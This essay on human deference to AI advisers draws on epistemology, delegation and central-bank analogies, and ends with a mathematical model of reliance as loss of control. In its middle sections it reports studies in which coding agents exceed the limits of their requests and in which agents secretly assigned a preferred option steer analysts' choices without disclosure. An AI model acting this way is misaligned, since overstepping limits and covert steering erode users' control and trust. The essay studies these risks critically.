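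Hardwig concluded from this that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to experts she recognises as such. She can raise objections, but only someone with the experts' training can judge whether they are any good. He allowed an exception when she has reason to doubt an expert's motives, for instance because the expert stands to gain from her decision or is covering for a colleague. Other experts have less need to question his motives because they can test his arguments directly.

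Honesty therefore matters more to laypeople than to experts. If the treasurer knew that her AI adviser never lied, she would lose one of her few reasonable grounds for rejecting its advice. She could still suspect that its training had led it to believe whatever suited its developer, as in the earlier example of the bank's bonds.

### When a person and an AI disagree

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, an AI does so 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they would on average get the following numbers right and wrong.

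| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| Person wrong | 28.5 | 1.5 |

They disagree on 32 questions, and the AI is right on 28.5 of those, or about 89 percent. More generally, if the person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

This is above one half whenever a is greater than h. If all she knows is that the AI is more accurate, she should defer to it whenever they disagree, and she will then be right on 95 questions out of 100. If she defers in only half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right on 82.5.

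Her own opinion should never override the AI's answer, but it helps her decide which answers to check. The AI's chance of being wrong is about 2 percent when she agrees with it and about 11 percent when she disagrees. In the earlier example, where an error costs the town 100 and a check costs 5 and catches 80 percent of errors, checking was worthwhile at error rates above 6.25 percent. She should therefore check only the answers she disagrees with. That costs the town an average of 3.8 per question, compared with 5 if she accepts every answer, so forming her own opinion first is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.2 per question.

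This benefit depends on her skill. If her accuracy fell from 70 to 55 percent, the AI would be wrong in only 6 percent of their disagreements. That is below the break-even rate, so she could no longer use her own opinion to decide which answers to check.

### Whether an authority's answer should replace one's own reasons

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that when people recognise an authority on a subject, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons for and against that belief rather than be added to them. She adapted this idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, recounts Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry or worried about a fine, but she sets those reasons aside instead of weighing them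 against the law.

Raz's argument for replacement resembles the arithmetic above. Someone who gives an authority's view extra weight but sometimes still sides with herself will make more mistakes than the authority in the cases where she overrules it. Zagzebski also cited experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75 percent of trials, which makes them right only 62.5 percent of the time.

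In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) considers Arnon Keren's objection that someone who disagrees with an authority can suspend judgment instead of yielding. In the example above, the AI is right in 89 percent of disagreements, so suspending judgment is better than yielding only if a false belief is more than about eight times as bad as a true one is good, which could be the case for a bond contract. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that people should follow it when it does. This is a good reply if the authority is well calibrated. But an AI that hasn't been told the treasurer's opinion can't take their disagreement into account, and the disagreement more than doubles the chance that the AI is wrong.

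Lackey objects that people can defer to an authority without setting aside their own reasons. If the treasurer treated the AI's answer as evidence strong enough to outweigh her own every time, she would be right just as often. The difference between outweighing evidence and setting it aside matters when an authority says something absurd. Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life, and accepts that the patient could conclude that the doctor is not an authority after all. Lackey asks how he could recognise the advice as absurd if he had set aside everything else he knew about pills. The objection is strong because he can notice the problem only by comparing the advice with his other evidence.

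Setting aside one's other evidence in favor of an authority's view could also protect bad authorities. Lackey points out that a cult member may sincerely judge that she will do better by believing what the group teaches, because the group has shaped the standards she judges by. And if two authorities contradict each other, someone who has set aside her other evidence has no good way to choose between them.

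Lackey proposes other rules that she thinks would work better, such as following an authority except when one knows it is wrong. The improvement depends on how well people know their own strengths. Suppose the treasurer feels certain about one question in ten, keeps her own answer on those, and follows the 95 percent accurate adviser on the rest. If she is right on 99 percent of her own answers, her overall accuracy rises to 95.4 percent. If she is right on only 90 percent of them, it falls to 94.5 percent. She would gain more on questions where she knew something the adviser didn't, such as that the town's largest employer was about to close. But people can be poor judges of when to make exceptions, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters were when they overruled a perfect AI.

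A moderate position therefore seems right. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the authority's reasons to their own. The treasurer can usually accept the adviser's forecast without arguing with it, as long as she watches for evidence that something has gone wrong.

Lackey's last objection to replacement, and the most relevant to dependence, is that someone who relies entirely on an authority has no need to gather other evidence, listen to opposing views or work out how her beliefs fit together. If she later rejects the authority, she has little to fall back on, which Lackey calls "epistemic catastrophe". The treasurer would face something like this if the town discovered that its adviser had been misjudging bond offers for three years. She would have to reconsider every decision the adviser had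 influenced, without having formed her own view on any of them.

### How a novice can recognise an expert

In the examples so far, the person knows which source is more accurate. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could find this out when two experts disagree and she can't assess the subject herself. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

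A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while another leaves several unanswered, and Goldman counted this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He warned that quick, polished replies are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too. The same warning applies to fluent language models.

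Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is very reliable, counting his followers adds nothing to the case for his opinion. Suppose an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time answers yes to a question. It is 19 times as likely to give that answer if the truth is yes as if the truth is no (0.95 / 0.05), so someone who began with no view should now be 95 percent confident in yes. If a second adviser with the same accuracy and independent errors also answers yes, the two answers together are 361 times as likely if the truth is yes (19 × 19), and her confidence should rise to about 99.7 percent. If the second adviser always repeats the first, its answer adds no evidence and her confidence should stay at 95 percent.

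The treasurer might make this mistake if she checked her adviser's answer with another product built on the same model, or with an accountant who had asked the same adviser. In either case, the apparent second opinion would come from the same source as the first.

Ratings and credentials raise a similar problem because they rest on the judgment of other experts. Evidence of bias is often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A town can find out whether the developer of an AI adviser earns money from the bonds the adviser recommends, even if nobody there can evaluate the bonds.

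Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess today may be checkable by anyone later. Few people can predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. The treasurer can likewise check her adviser's tax forecasts once the year's receipts arrive. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people came to distrust a consistently wrong model when they received feedback on its answers.

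Many decisions never get such a clear test. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) also notes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing claims because that authority makes them. Even someone who intends to set her own judgment aside must first use it to decide whom to follow, and must keep using it if she wants to be able to revise that decision.

### Whether people can trust AI or only rely on it

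Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can be an authority. Lange, drawing partly on work by Rico Hauswald, argues that some AI systems qualify because they are more reliable than their users in a particular field. Some definitions of authority require beliefs and an ability to communicate reasons, but Lange rejects those definitions because of the role AI already plays. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that an AI can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), a reply to Hauswald, Mizrahi argues that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility for what they say. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* criticises revising concepts such as testimony to fit AI, on the grounds that this does little to settle the important questions.

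If the AI is right 95 percent of the time and the treasurer 70 percent, she will be right more often by following it, whether or not it deserves to be called an authority. Zagzebski accepts that even a satellite navigation system can be authoritative in this limited sense, though she thinks authority between people involves something more.

Responsibility affects how confident people can be that a source will stay reliable. An auditor who could lose her licence has a reason to stay careful, and a treasurer who relies on her can take that into account without understanding the audit. An AI has no licence to lose, so the treasurer needs another reason to expect it to stay accurate, such as regular outside testing or a developer that would have to pay for its errors.

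A parallel debate is about whether people can trust AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a common philosophical view that people can rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair, but cannot genuinely trust it, because genuine trust requires the trusted party to have motives such as good will. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not they should. In one study, participants thought it made sense to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People judge whether an AI seems ethical and sincere as well as whether it performs well.

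The acceleration argument requires only that people rely on AI, so it does not depend on who is right about trust. But people's impressions of an AI's character could make their reliance depend less on its accuracy. If the treasurer follows her adviser partly because it seems sincere, she may keep following it even if it becomes less accurate.

Lange thinks that replacing one's own reasons with an AI's judgment is riskier than replacing them with a human expert's. Users may assume that a very successful system has already considered everything they know. They may also miss its mistakes because it doesn't hesitate or contradict itself as a confused expert might. This description fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which can express doubt and give reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

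Lange's own proposal is that users should treat a reliable AI's answer as a weighty reason alongside their own. In practice, they would defer to the AI unless they found one of four problems:

- The question falls outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

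The rule is sensible, but it requires users who can recognise the problems. A treasurer who no longer remembered what drives tax receipts might not realise that a factory closure was relevant, let alone ask whether the adviser knew about it. Lange expects his account to slow the loss of expertise by keeping people engaged. It would do so only if they kept looking for exceptions, and with a very reliable adviser they would seldom find any.

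### The case for thinking for oneself

In a 1784 essay on the meaning of enlightenment, Immanuel Kant urged people to have the courage to use their own understanding. He blamed laziness and cowardice for making them rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor for their diet.

Hardwig cited Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself as an example of a romantic and unrealistic ideal. Someone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and poorly tested beliefs. But Kant was mainly criticizing people who could use their own judgment and didn't bother to. Their failure is closer to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender than to a considered decision to follow an expert. Zagzebski likewise denies that Kant's work supports complete self-reliance, and she regards deferring to a well-chosen authority as a way of governing oneself.

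John Stuart Mill gave a different defence of independent thought in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who never hear a true opinion challenged end up holding it as a dead dogma, without understanding its meaning or the grounds for it. He also compared mental powers to muscles, which improve only with use. Neither argument assumes that the accepted opinion is false, so both apply to a truthful AI. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* draws on Mill to discuss using AI against misinformation. It warns that a centralised approach could make people overconfident in fallible authorities, whether AI systems or human experts, and recommends that AI support public argument between people.

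In a 2006 essay on testimony, Elizabeth Fricker imagined a superior being that could find out everything without taking anyone's word for it. Its knowledge would be more secure than people's, because nobody else's lies or mistakes could mislead it. But people who tried to rely only on themselves would know very little. Fricker therefore thought it rational for people to accept what others say when those others are better placed to know, as long as they are careful about whom they believe.

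### An adviser that is never wrong

These writers defend at least three different goods: reaching beliefs on one's own, understanding why they are true, and being able to tell when to stop trusting someone. Imagining an adviser that is never wrong helps to separate them, because the risk of being misled is then no longer a reason to object to following it.

Even a perfect adviser can't give someone the satisfaction of working out an answer alone. A person doing a crossword doesn't want to be told the solution, however reliable the source. This is a loss for people who value the work, but it is a weak reason for the treasurer to forecast tax receipts by hand, because the town mainly wants the forecast to be right. Self-reliance may matter more for convictions that people think should be their own, including moral ones.

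The loss of understanding is more serious. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a colleague's brief report. The oncologist may know the diagnosis is correct, but she can't answer the patient's questions about it. The treasurer was in a similar position when a councillor asked why the town had refinanced its loan. A perfect adviser could give her the right explanation to repeat, but she would understand it only if she could use it, for example to work out whether refinancing would still have made sense at a higher interest rate.

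She could ask the adviser that question too, so understanding would be less useful to her if a perfect adviser were always available. She would still need it to take responsibility for the decision in front of the council. This objection applies to collecting answers without following the reasons, not to using the adviser as a teacher. It also applies to replacing good reasons one already has. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) considers Zagzebski's view especially problematic when a person and an authority already agree. If the treasurer had correctly worked out why the loan was a good idea, and then believed it only because the adviser agreed, she would have the same true belief with less understanding behind it.

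The treasurer needs to be able to tell when to stop trusting her adviser, unless she knows that it is never wrong. No record of correct answers can prove that, and she can't even compile such a record unless she or somebody else can recognise a correct answer.

Suppose she has only her own judgment to go on. The table shows how often she would disagree with advisers of different accuracy on yes-or-no questions, again assuming her errors and theirs are independent.

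| Her own accuracy | Adviser always right | Adviser right 95% of the time | Adviser right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 70% | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If she is right 95 percent of the time, she will disagree with the worst of these advisers almost three times as often as with the perfect one. The three will look nearly the same to her if she is right 70 percent of the time, and identical if she is guessing. Suppose the adviser's accuracy fell from 95 to 90 percent after an update. If her own accuracy were 95 percent, she would need about 370 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If it were 70 percent, she would need about 4,300.

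### How rational deference can undermine itself

It is rational for someone to defer to an adviser if she has good evidence that it is more reliable than she is. Part of that evidence comes from judging its answers herself, and she may get worse at this if she defers, because she gets less practice. The experiments described earlier suggest that people learn less when AI gives them the answers, although there is less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have.

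If the treasurer's accuracy fell from 95 to 70 percent, she would have a stronger reason to follow a 95 percent accurate adviser, because it would now be much more accurate than she was. She would also find it much harder to notice if the adviser got worse. Each decision to defer could still have been reasonable, since the adviser's answer was at least as likely to be right as her own. Her accuracy would have fallen from lack of practice, but skipping practice once would have made almost no difference.

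This does not always happen. The evidence she gathered in her first year still counts if the adviser and the questions she asks it have not changed much. Where results are easy to see, as with tax forecasts, she can keep testing the adviser even if she cannot forecast herself. The risk is greatest for advice that only a skilled person could judge, such as whether to refinance a loan.

A user can rely on other people's checks instead of her own, but they may have the same reason not to check. Suppose 1,000 towns use the adviser, and there is a 1 percent chance that its latest version has a fault that would cost each town 100. A check costs 5 and has an 80 percent chance of finding the fault. The check is worth only 0.8 to a single town, so a town considering only its own interests would be right to skip it. If the town that found the fault could warn the others in time, the same check would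 be worth 800 to all of them together. But the towns may all skip the check because each leaves it to the others.

The towns do not all need to check the advice. They could share the cost of a few auditors, much as people already rely on a few experts for most subjects. Hardwig accepted long chains in which each person relies on the next, but he insisted that the chain end with someone who has the evidence. The auditors would therefore have to be able to judge the advice independently. If they had learned municipal finance from the same adviser, or used it to carry out their audits, their agreement might add as little as that of the guru's followers, because they would be approving the adviser out of the same trust they were supposed to check.

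## Handing over judgment and handing over goals

The fourth step of the acceleration argument is that people whose skills have faded hand more decisions to the AI. Usage data from one coding agent show that experienced users leave more of the individual steps to it. But in a typical session, people still make most of the decisions about what to do, and the data don't show that lost skill makes anyone delegate more. An honest AI can also shape decisions that people believe they are still making themselves, because it fills in whatever their goals leave open and chooses which true things to tell them.

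### A scale of delegation

The treasurer could hand over anything from a single fact to the aims of the town's finances.

| What she asks for | Example | What she still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "How much interest would we save by refinancing the loan?" | Whether the saving is worth the risk, and whether to refinance |
| A recommendation | "Should we refinance the loan?" | Whether to follow the advice |
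| A decision towards a stated goal | "Refinance whenever it lowers our total interest, but never let reserves fall below $2 million." | The goal, the limits and whether to continue the arrangement |
| A choice of goal | "Work out what our finances should aim for, and manage them accordingly." | Whether to keep the adviser |

In her first year, she fit the first two rows of the table. She still formally fits the second, but signing a budget after a quick read is close to letting the adviser decide.

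The treasurer doesn't always give up more with each row of the table. The question "Should we refinance the loan?" states no goal, so the adviser has to supply one, whereas the instruction in the third row states both a goal and a limit. A treasurer who follows every recommendation may therefore have less control than one who lets the adviser act within clear limits. The last row is different because the town's goals belong to the council and the residents who elected it, so she has no right to give them away.

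### Keeping the ends and delegating the means

Many people think that delegation is safe as long as people hand over only the means and keep control of the ends. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a version of this for democracies in which, roughly, citizens choose the aims while experts and politicians work out how to achieve them. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998), drawing on his earlier work, describes the ideal as each citizen having an equal say in society's overall aims. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), Christiano considers how experts can contribute to decisions without taking that say away.

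The economist Robin Hanson proposed a stricter separation, which he summarised as voting on values and betting on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. People would then bet on whether a proposed policy would raise that measure, and the policy would become law if bettors clearly expected it to do so. A town could copy this by having its council define a welfare score and letting an AI choose whatever raised it most. Anything the council left out of the score, such as the condition of the roads, could suffer as a result.

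Central banks already work in a similar way. In 1994, the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished a bank's freedom to choose its goals from its freedom to choose its instruments. The Bank of England can choose its instruments but not its goals. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2 percent, and the Bank sets the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. Most voters couldn't say what the rate should be, but anyone can look up the inflation figures and see whether the Bank hit its target.

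This works because the target is a number, the public can observe the result, and Parliament can change the arrangement. The treasurer's instruction to keep at least $2 million in reserve has the same advantages, unlike an instruction to "keep the town's finances healthy."

Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, objects to arrangements that bypass citizens to get around their ignorance or disagreements. She wants people to have democratic control over more than broad aims. Her objection is strongest when people care about the means themselves. Residents may not care which bank holds the reserves, but they will care whether the town balances its budget by raising taxes or closing the library.

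### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't keep values out of their work even when they only want to establish facts. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, scientists should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

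Suppose the council wants to build a new library wing and the treasurer asks whether tax receipts will cover it. If going ahead wrongly would cost the town A and holding back wrongly would cost B, the council should go ahead only if the probability that receipts will cover it is above

A / (A + B)

One councillor thinks a half-finished building would be nine times as bad as a needless delay, so she wants to be 90 percent sure before going ahead. Another thinks it would be three times as bad, so 75 percent is enough for him. If the adviser is 85 percent sure, it applies his standard by answering "yes" and hers by answering "we can't count on it". Neither councillor would notice that the adviser had made a value judgment.

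Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This is a good reason to want calibrated AI, since an adviser that reports a probability of 85 percent leaves the choice to the council. But calibration only reduces the problem. Rudner had anticipated the reply and argued that reporting a probability of 85 percent already means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. A tax forecast also rests on dozens of smaller judgments, such as whether to treat a factory closure as permanent, and nobody could read a report that gave a probability for each one.

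### How vague goals become precise

Goals often become precise only when someone has to act on them. In 1977, the US Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue "stable prices" without saying how stable. The Federal Reserve was meant to choose how to reach that goal, but it also defined the goal in 2012, when it announced that it would aim for 2 percent inflation.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs or changing files, constantly have to fill such gaps. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study in which three coding agents received 2,208 requests about managing software systems, all with important details deliberately left out. The agents crossed at least one limit set in the test scenarios in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs. Because every request was incomplete, these rates are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in ordinary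 work. In another study described there, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went beyond the request in 17.1 percent of tests when its instructions lacked a sentence telling it to get the user's consent, and in none when they included it.

Clearer instructions may also make an agent's analysis less sensitive to how someone presents the task. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents data on whether an exposure caused disease. One version of the prompt specified that the goal was to estimate the exposure's total effect. Another added that follow-up visits and medication came after the exposure, because adjusting for an exposure's consequences can hide part of its harm. The paper concludes that such clarifications may reduce framing effects when users have a clear sense of the right analysis. But a user needs some statistical training to think of the second clarification,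 and a treasurer who has lost her skills will find it harder to give instructions precise enough to protect her goals.

### Two true briefings

Even an adviser that understands the goal has to decide what to mention. Suppose the town expects to be $350,000 short next year and the council asks whether to close the library. Everything in both of these briefings is true.

| Briefing A | Briefing B |
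|---|---|
| The library costs $400,000 a year, which is more than the shortfall. | The library takes 2 percent of the town's $20 million budget. |
| Visits have fallen by a quarter in ten years, from 60,000 to 45,000. | Visits have risen by an eighth in two years, from 40,000 to 45,000. |
| The roof will need a $600,000 repair within five years. | If the library closes, the town must repay a $300,000 state grant, so it would save only $100,000 in the first year. |
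| Residents can use the next town's library, four miles away, for free. | One visitor in five has no internet at home, and no bus runs to the next town. |

A council would probably close the library if it read only Briefing A and keep it open if it read only Briefing B. An adviser could write either briefing without saying anything false, insincere or overconfident.

Ordinary checking wouldn't help much, because the treasurer could verify every sentence in Briefing A and still not learn about the grant. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, her chance of catching the problem would be close to zero unless she already knew enough about library funding to ask about grants. Someone who can still do the work themselves is therefore better protected against an accurate but selective briefing than someone who can only check its facts.

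Every adviser has to select what to report, because a complete account would be too long to read, so what matters is how it selects. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told Claude Code to select findings that supported a hypothesis. Its statistical estimates barely changed, but its written conclusions became supportive almost every time. Anyone who read only the conclusions would have got a different impression from someone who looked at the estimates.

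That agent was following an instruction, and agents don't always select in this way. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) tested whether coding agents choose analyses based on the results they produce, and observed Claude explicitly refusing to pick the most compelling finding. The paper warns that this doesn't establish that Claude models are resistant to such selection, because the behaviour depends on the model and the context. In the same work, AI reviewers judged up to 99.5 percent of one set of analyses to be methodologically sound, but two sound analyses can still point to different decisions.

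### An honest agent with a hidden preference

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested how much an honest agent can influence choices like these. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. Along the way they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

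- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms by adjusting for their starting levels or by comparing their changes over time
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

For each decision, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know it had been assigned a side. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agents were not allowed to distort the data and had to change position if the evidence went against them.

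The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Some had stated a preference before the agent argued for either option. They switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent favoured the other option and in 6 percent when it agreed with them.

The first of the four decisions was partly about goals. A cooperative short of land would want more crops per hectare, while one short of money would want more per dollar spent. Analysts went along with the agent on this decision 92 percent of the time, compared with 81 to 90 percent on the other three, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. With only 50 analysts, the differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that analysts were less willing to defer on this choice than on the technical ones.

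The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Among analysts whose agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent of the others (p = 0.069). By then the analysts could compare an estimate of the programme's effect with a stated threshold, a 3 to 4 percent increase in productivity. A precise target is supposed to protect against the agent's influence, but this one didn't specify how to measure productivity, and the agent had already influenced that choice. In an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned to the agent on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

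The analysts may not have reasoned badly. Both options were defensible, and a good argument for one of them is a reason to choose it. But if the coin had landed the other way, most of them would have chosen the other option, and they didn't seem aware of this. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the rest. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

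Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Its trial undermines that assumption but probably exaggerates the everyday effect, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their influence, and nobody had a real farm at stake. Honest agents still steered the analysts, but the researchers didn't compare them with dishonest ones, so the trial can't show that honesty made the analysts more compliant.

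The agent may have helped in other ways. Analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the 11 who chose to work without it. Serious methodological errors were also less common among those who used it (3 of 50, compared with 6 of 11). But the 11 who worked without it were less experienced on average, which may explain these differences.

### Deferring on moral questions

Suppose the treasurer also asks the adviser whether closing the library would be unfair to residents who have no internet at home. It says yes, and she believes it because its answers are usually right. Philosophers call this relying on moral testimony.

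In a 2009 paper, Alison Hills argued that something is wrong with this even if the testimony is true and the listener knows it. She imagined Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts it. She may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she couldn't explain it to anyone or work out what to think about a slightly different case. If she gives up meat, she also won't be doing so for the reasons that make eating it wrong. Hills's objection still allows the treasurer to take advice. She could ask the adviser which people use the library and what they would lose, then use the answers to reach her own view.

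Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that people often have good reason to ask others what they ought to do, for instance when their own interests might bias them. Someone who asks because she wants to do the right thing, and then does it, seems to deserve credit. David Enoch added in 2014 that a person whose mistake would wrong others should reduce the risk of making it. If someone else's moral judgment is more reliable, a person who insists on working out the answer alone puts others at risk for the sake of her own understanding.

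Enoch's argument is strong for officials, since residents would suffer from the treasurer's mistakes. But it applies only if she has reason to think the adviser is more reliable than she is about fairness. Three years of accurate tax forecasts don't give her that reason, and no later event will show whether closing the library was fair. Deferring to an AI is therefore harder to justify on moral questions than on factual ones, even if the AI happens to be wise.

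People may choose advisers that already agree with them. When 95 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* explained their preference among AI advisers, 31 said that the one they preferred matched their own thinking, values or choices. Such an adviser is less likely to replace a person's goals, but also less likely to point out a mistake in them.

### What users of AI agents hand over

The best evidence on what people hand over to AI in real work comes from Anthropic, which can observe how customers use Claude Code. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and its figures mostly describe software work.

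Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by about 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users.

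Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing how they supervise, stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every action. That is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections. But someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, because she can refuse it before it happens. So more interruptions don't prove that experienced users supervise as closely as before. People who stayed for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start.

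Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would expect fewer interventions as an AI improves under the acceleration argument, but we would also expect fewer if there were simply fewer mistakes to correct.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A language model classified the decisions by reading transcripts. It could credit a decision to the user even if the agent had talked her into it, as happened to many of the analysts in the trial, so the 70 percent figure may overstate how much users decided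 for themselves.

In the same data, each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice, and the pattern held across different kinds of work. This doesn't fit the fourth step well, because if people delegate for lack of skill, novices should leave the most to the agent. Experts probably give instructions that an agent can follow for longer without help. The number of actions measures how much work people delegate, not how important the decisions are, and the data don't track anyone whose skills were fading. Still, the result suggests that people often hand over more because they know what they want.

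People also scrutinise plans more than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to take a particular action but rejected 39 percent of its plans. Most of the actions were probably routine, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users were careless, though Anthropic suspects many approved them reflexively.

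From August 14, 2026, new sessions on several paid plans started by default in a mode where an automated check reviews actions instead of the user. About a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skipped requests for the user's approval. For everyone else who accepted the new default, a company's product decision caused the handover, which can happen without users gradually trusting the AI more or losing skill.

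### What truthfulness would need to protect goals

Truthfulness helps protect people's goals. If the treasurer wants to keep the library open, she needs to know what that would cost, and a false answer could lead her to undermine that goal. An honest adviser would also have to answer sincerely if she asked which option it favoured. But she might not think to ask, and the adviser might not know what had shaped its recommendation.

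To protect her goals more fully, an adviser would need a duty to mention any fact that would change the decision of someone with those goals. If the council mainly wants to fill next year's gap, the $300,000 grant is such a fact, and Briefing A should have included it. The adviser can apply this test only if it knows what the council wants, so when the goal is unclear, it should ask or state the goal it has assumed.

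An AI adviser should also disclose when a conclusion depends on a choice the user could reasonably make differently. If the farming programme met its threshold when measured per hectare but missed it per dollar, the analyst needs to know both results. Turner suggests giving an AI assistant standing instructions to make such choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. If the adviser favours one option, it should say so. A lawyer's one-sided argument does little harm in court because everyone knows which side she represents, but the analysts in the study didn't know their agents favoured one side.

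These duties make briefings longer, so a busy treasurer may skip the part she needs. They are also harder to enforce than truthfulness, because whether an omission matters depends on the reader's goals. One way to test for important omissions would be to let people decide after reading a briefing, show them what it left out, and count how many change their minds.

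## A mathematical model of reliance as loss of control

An AI that can only give advice may still gain control over what a person does, because the person's habit of following it can grow. In Oberman's mathematical model, reliance grows only when the AI sends messages that build it, such as flattery. But if good answers also build reliance, according to the acceleration argument, then reliance can grow without flattery or similar messages. Whether the person is then worse off depends on whether we judge the AI by what it does or by what it could do.

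### How reliance grows and fades

Some AI safety researchers have proposed "boxing" a powerful AI, for example by letting it answer questions but not act. This seems safe because people can always ignore its answers. Oberman replies that people are free to ignore any single answer, but the share they ignore may shrink over a long relationship.

The model uses ε (epsilon) for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, she does what the adviser recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes:

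ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how fast reliance fades. Suppose the treasurer follows her adviser on 20 percent of decisions, and both rates are 0.1. Fading subtracts 2 percentage points and the message adds 8, so she follows the adviser on 26 percent of decisions in the next round. The gains shrink as her reliance rises, because fewer decisions are left for the adviser to influence. Growth stops when the two effects balance, at η/(η + δ), which is 50 percent here.

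Oberman calls the equation a caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.

### Power as a guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the best result she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. This is the result of the plan that does best against the most harmful messages the adviser could send. Her plan can't depend on those messages, and ε stays fixed in the calculation.

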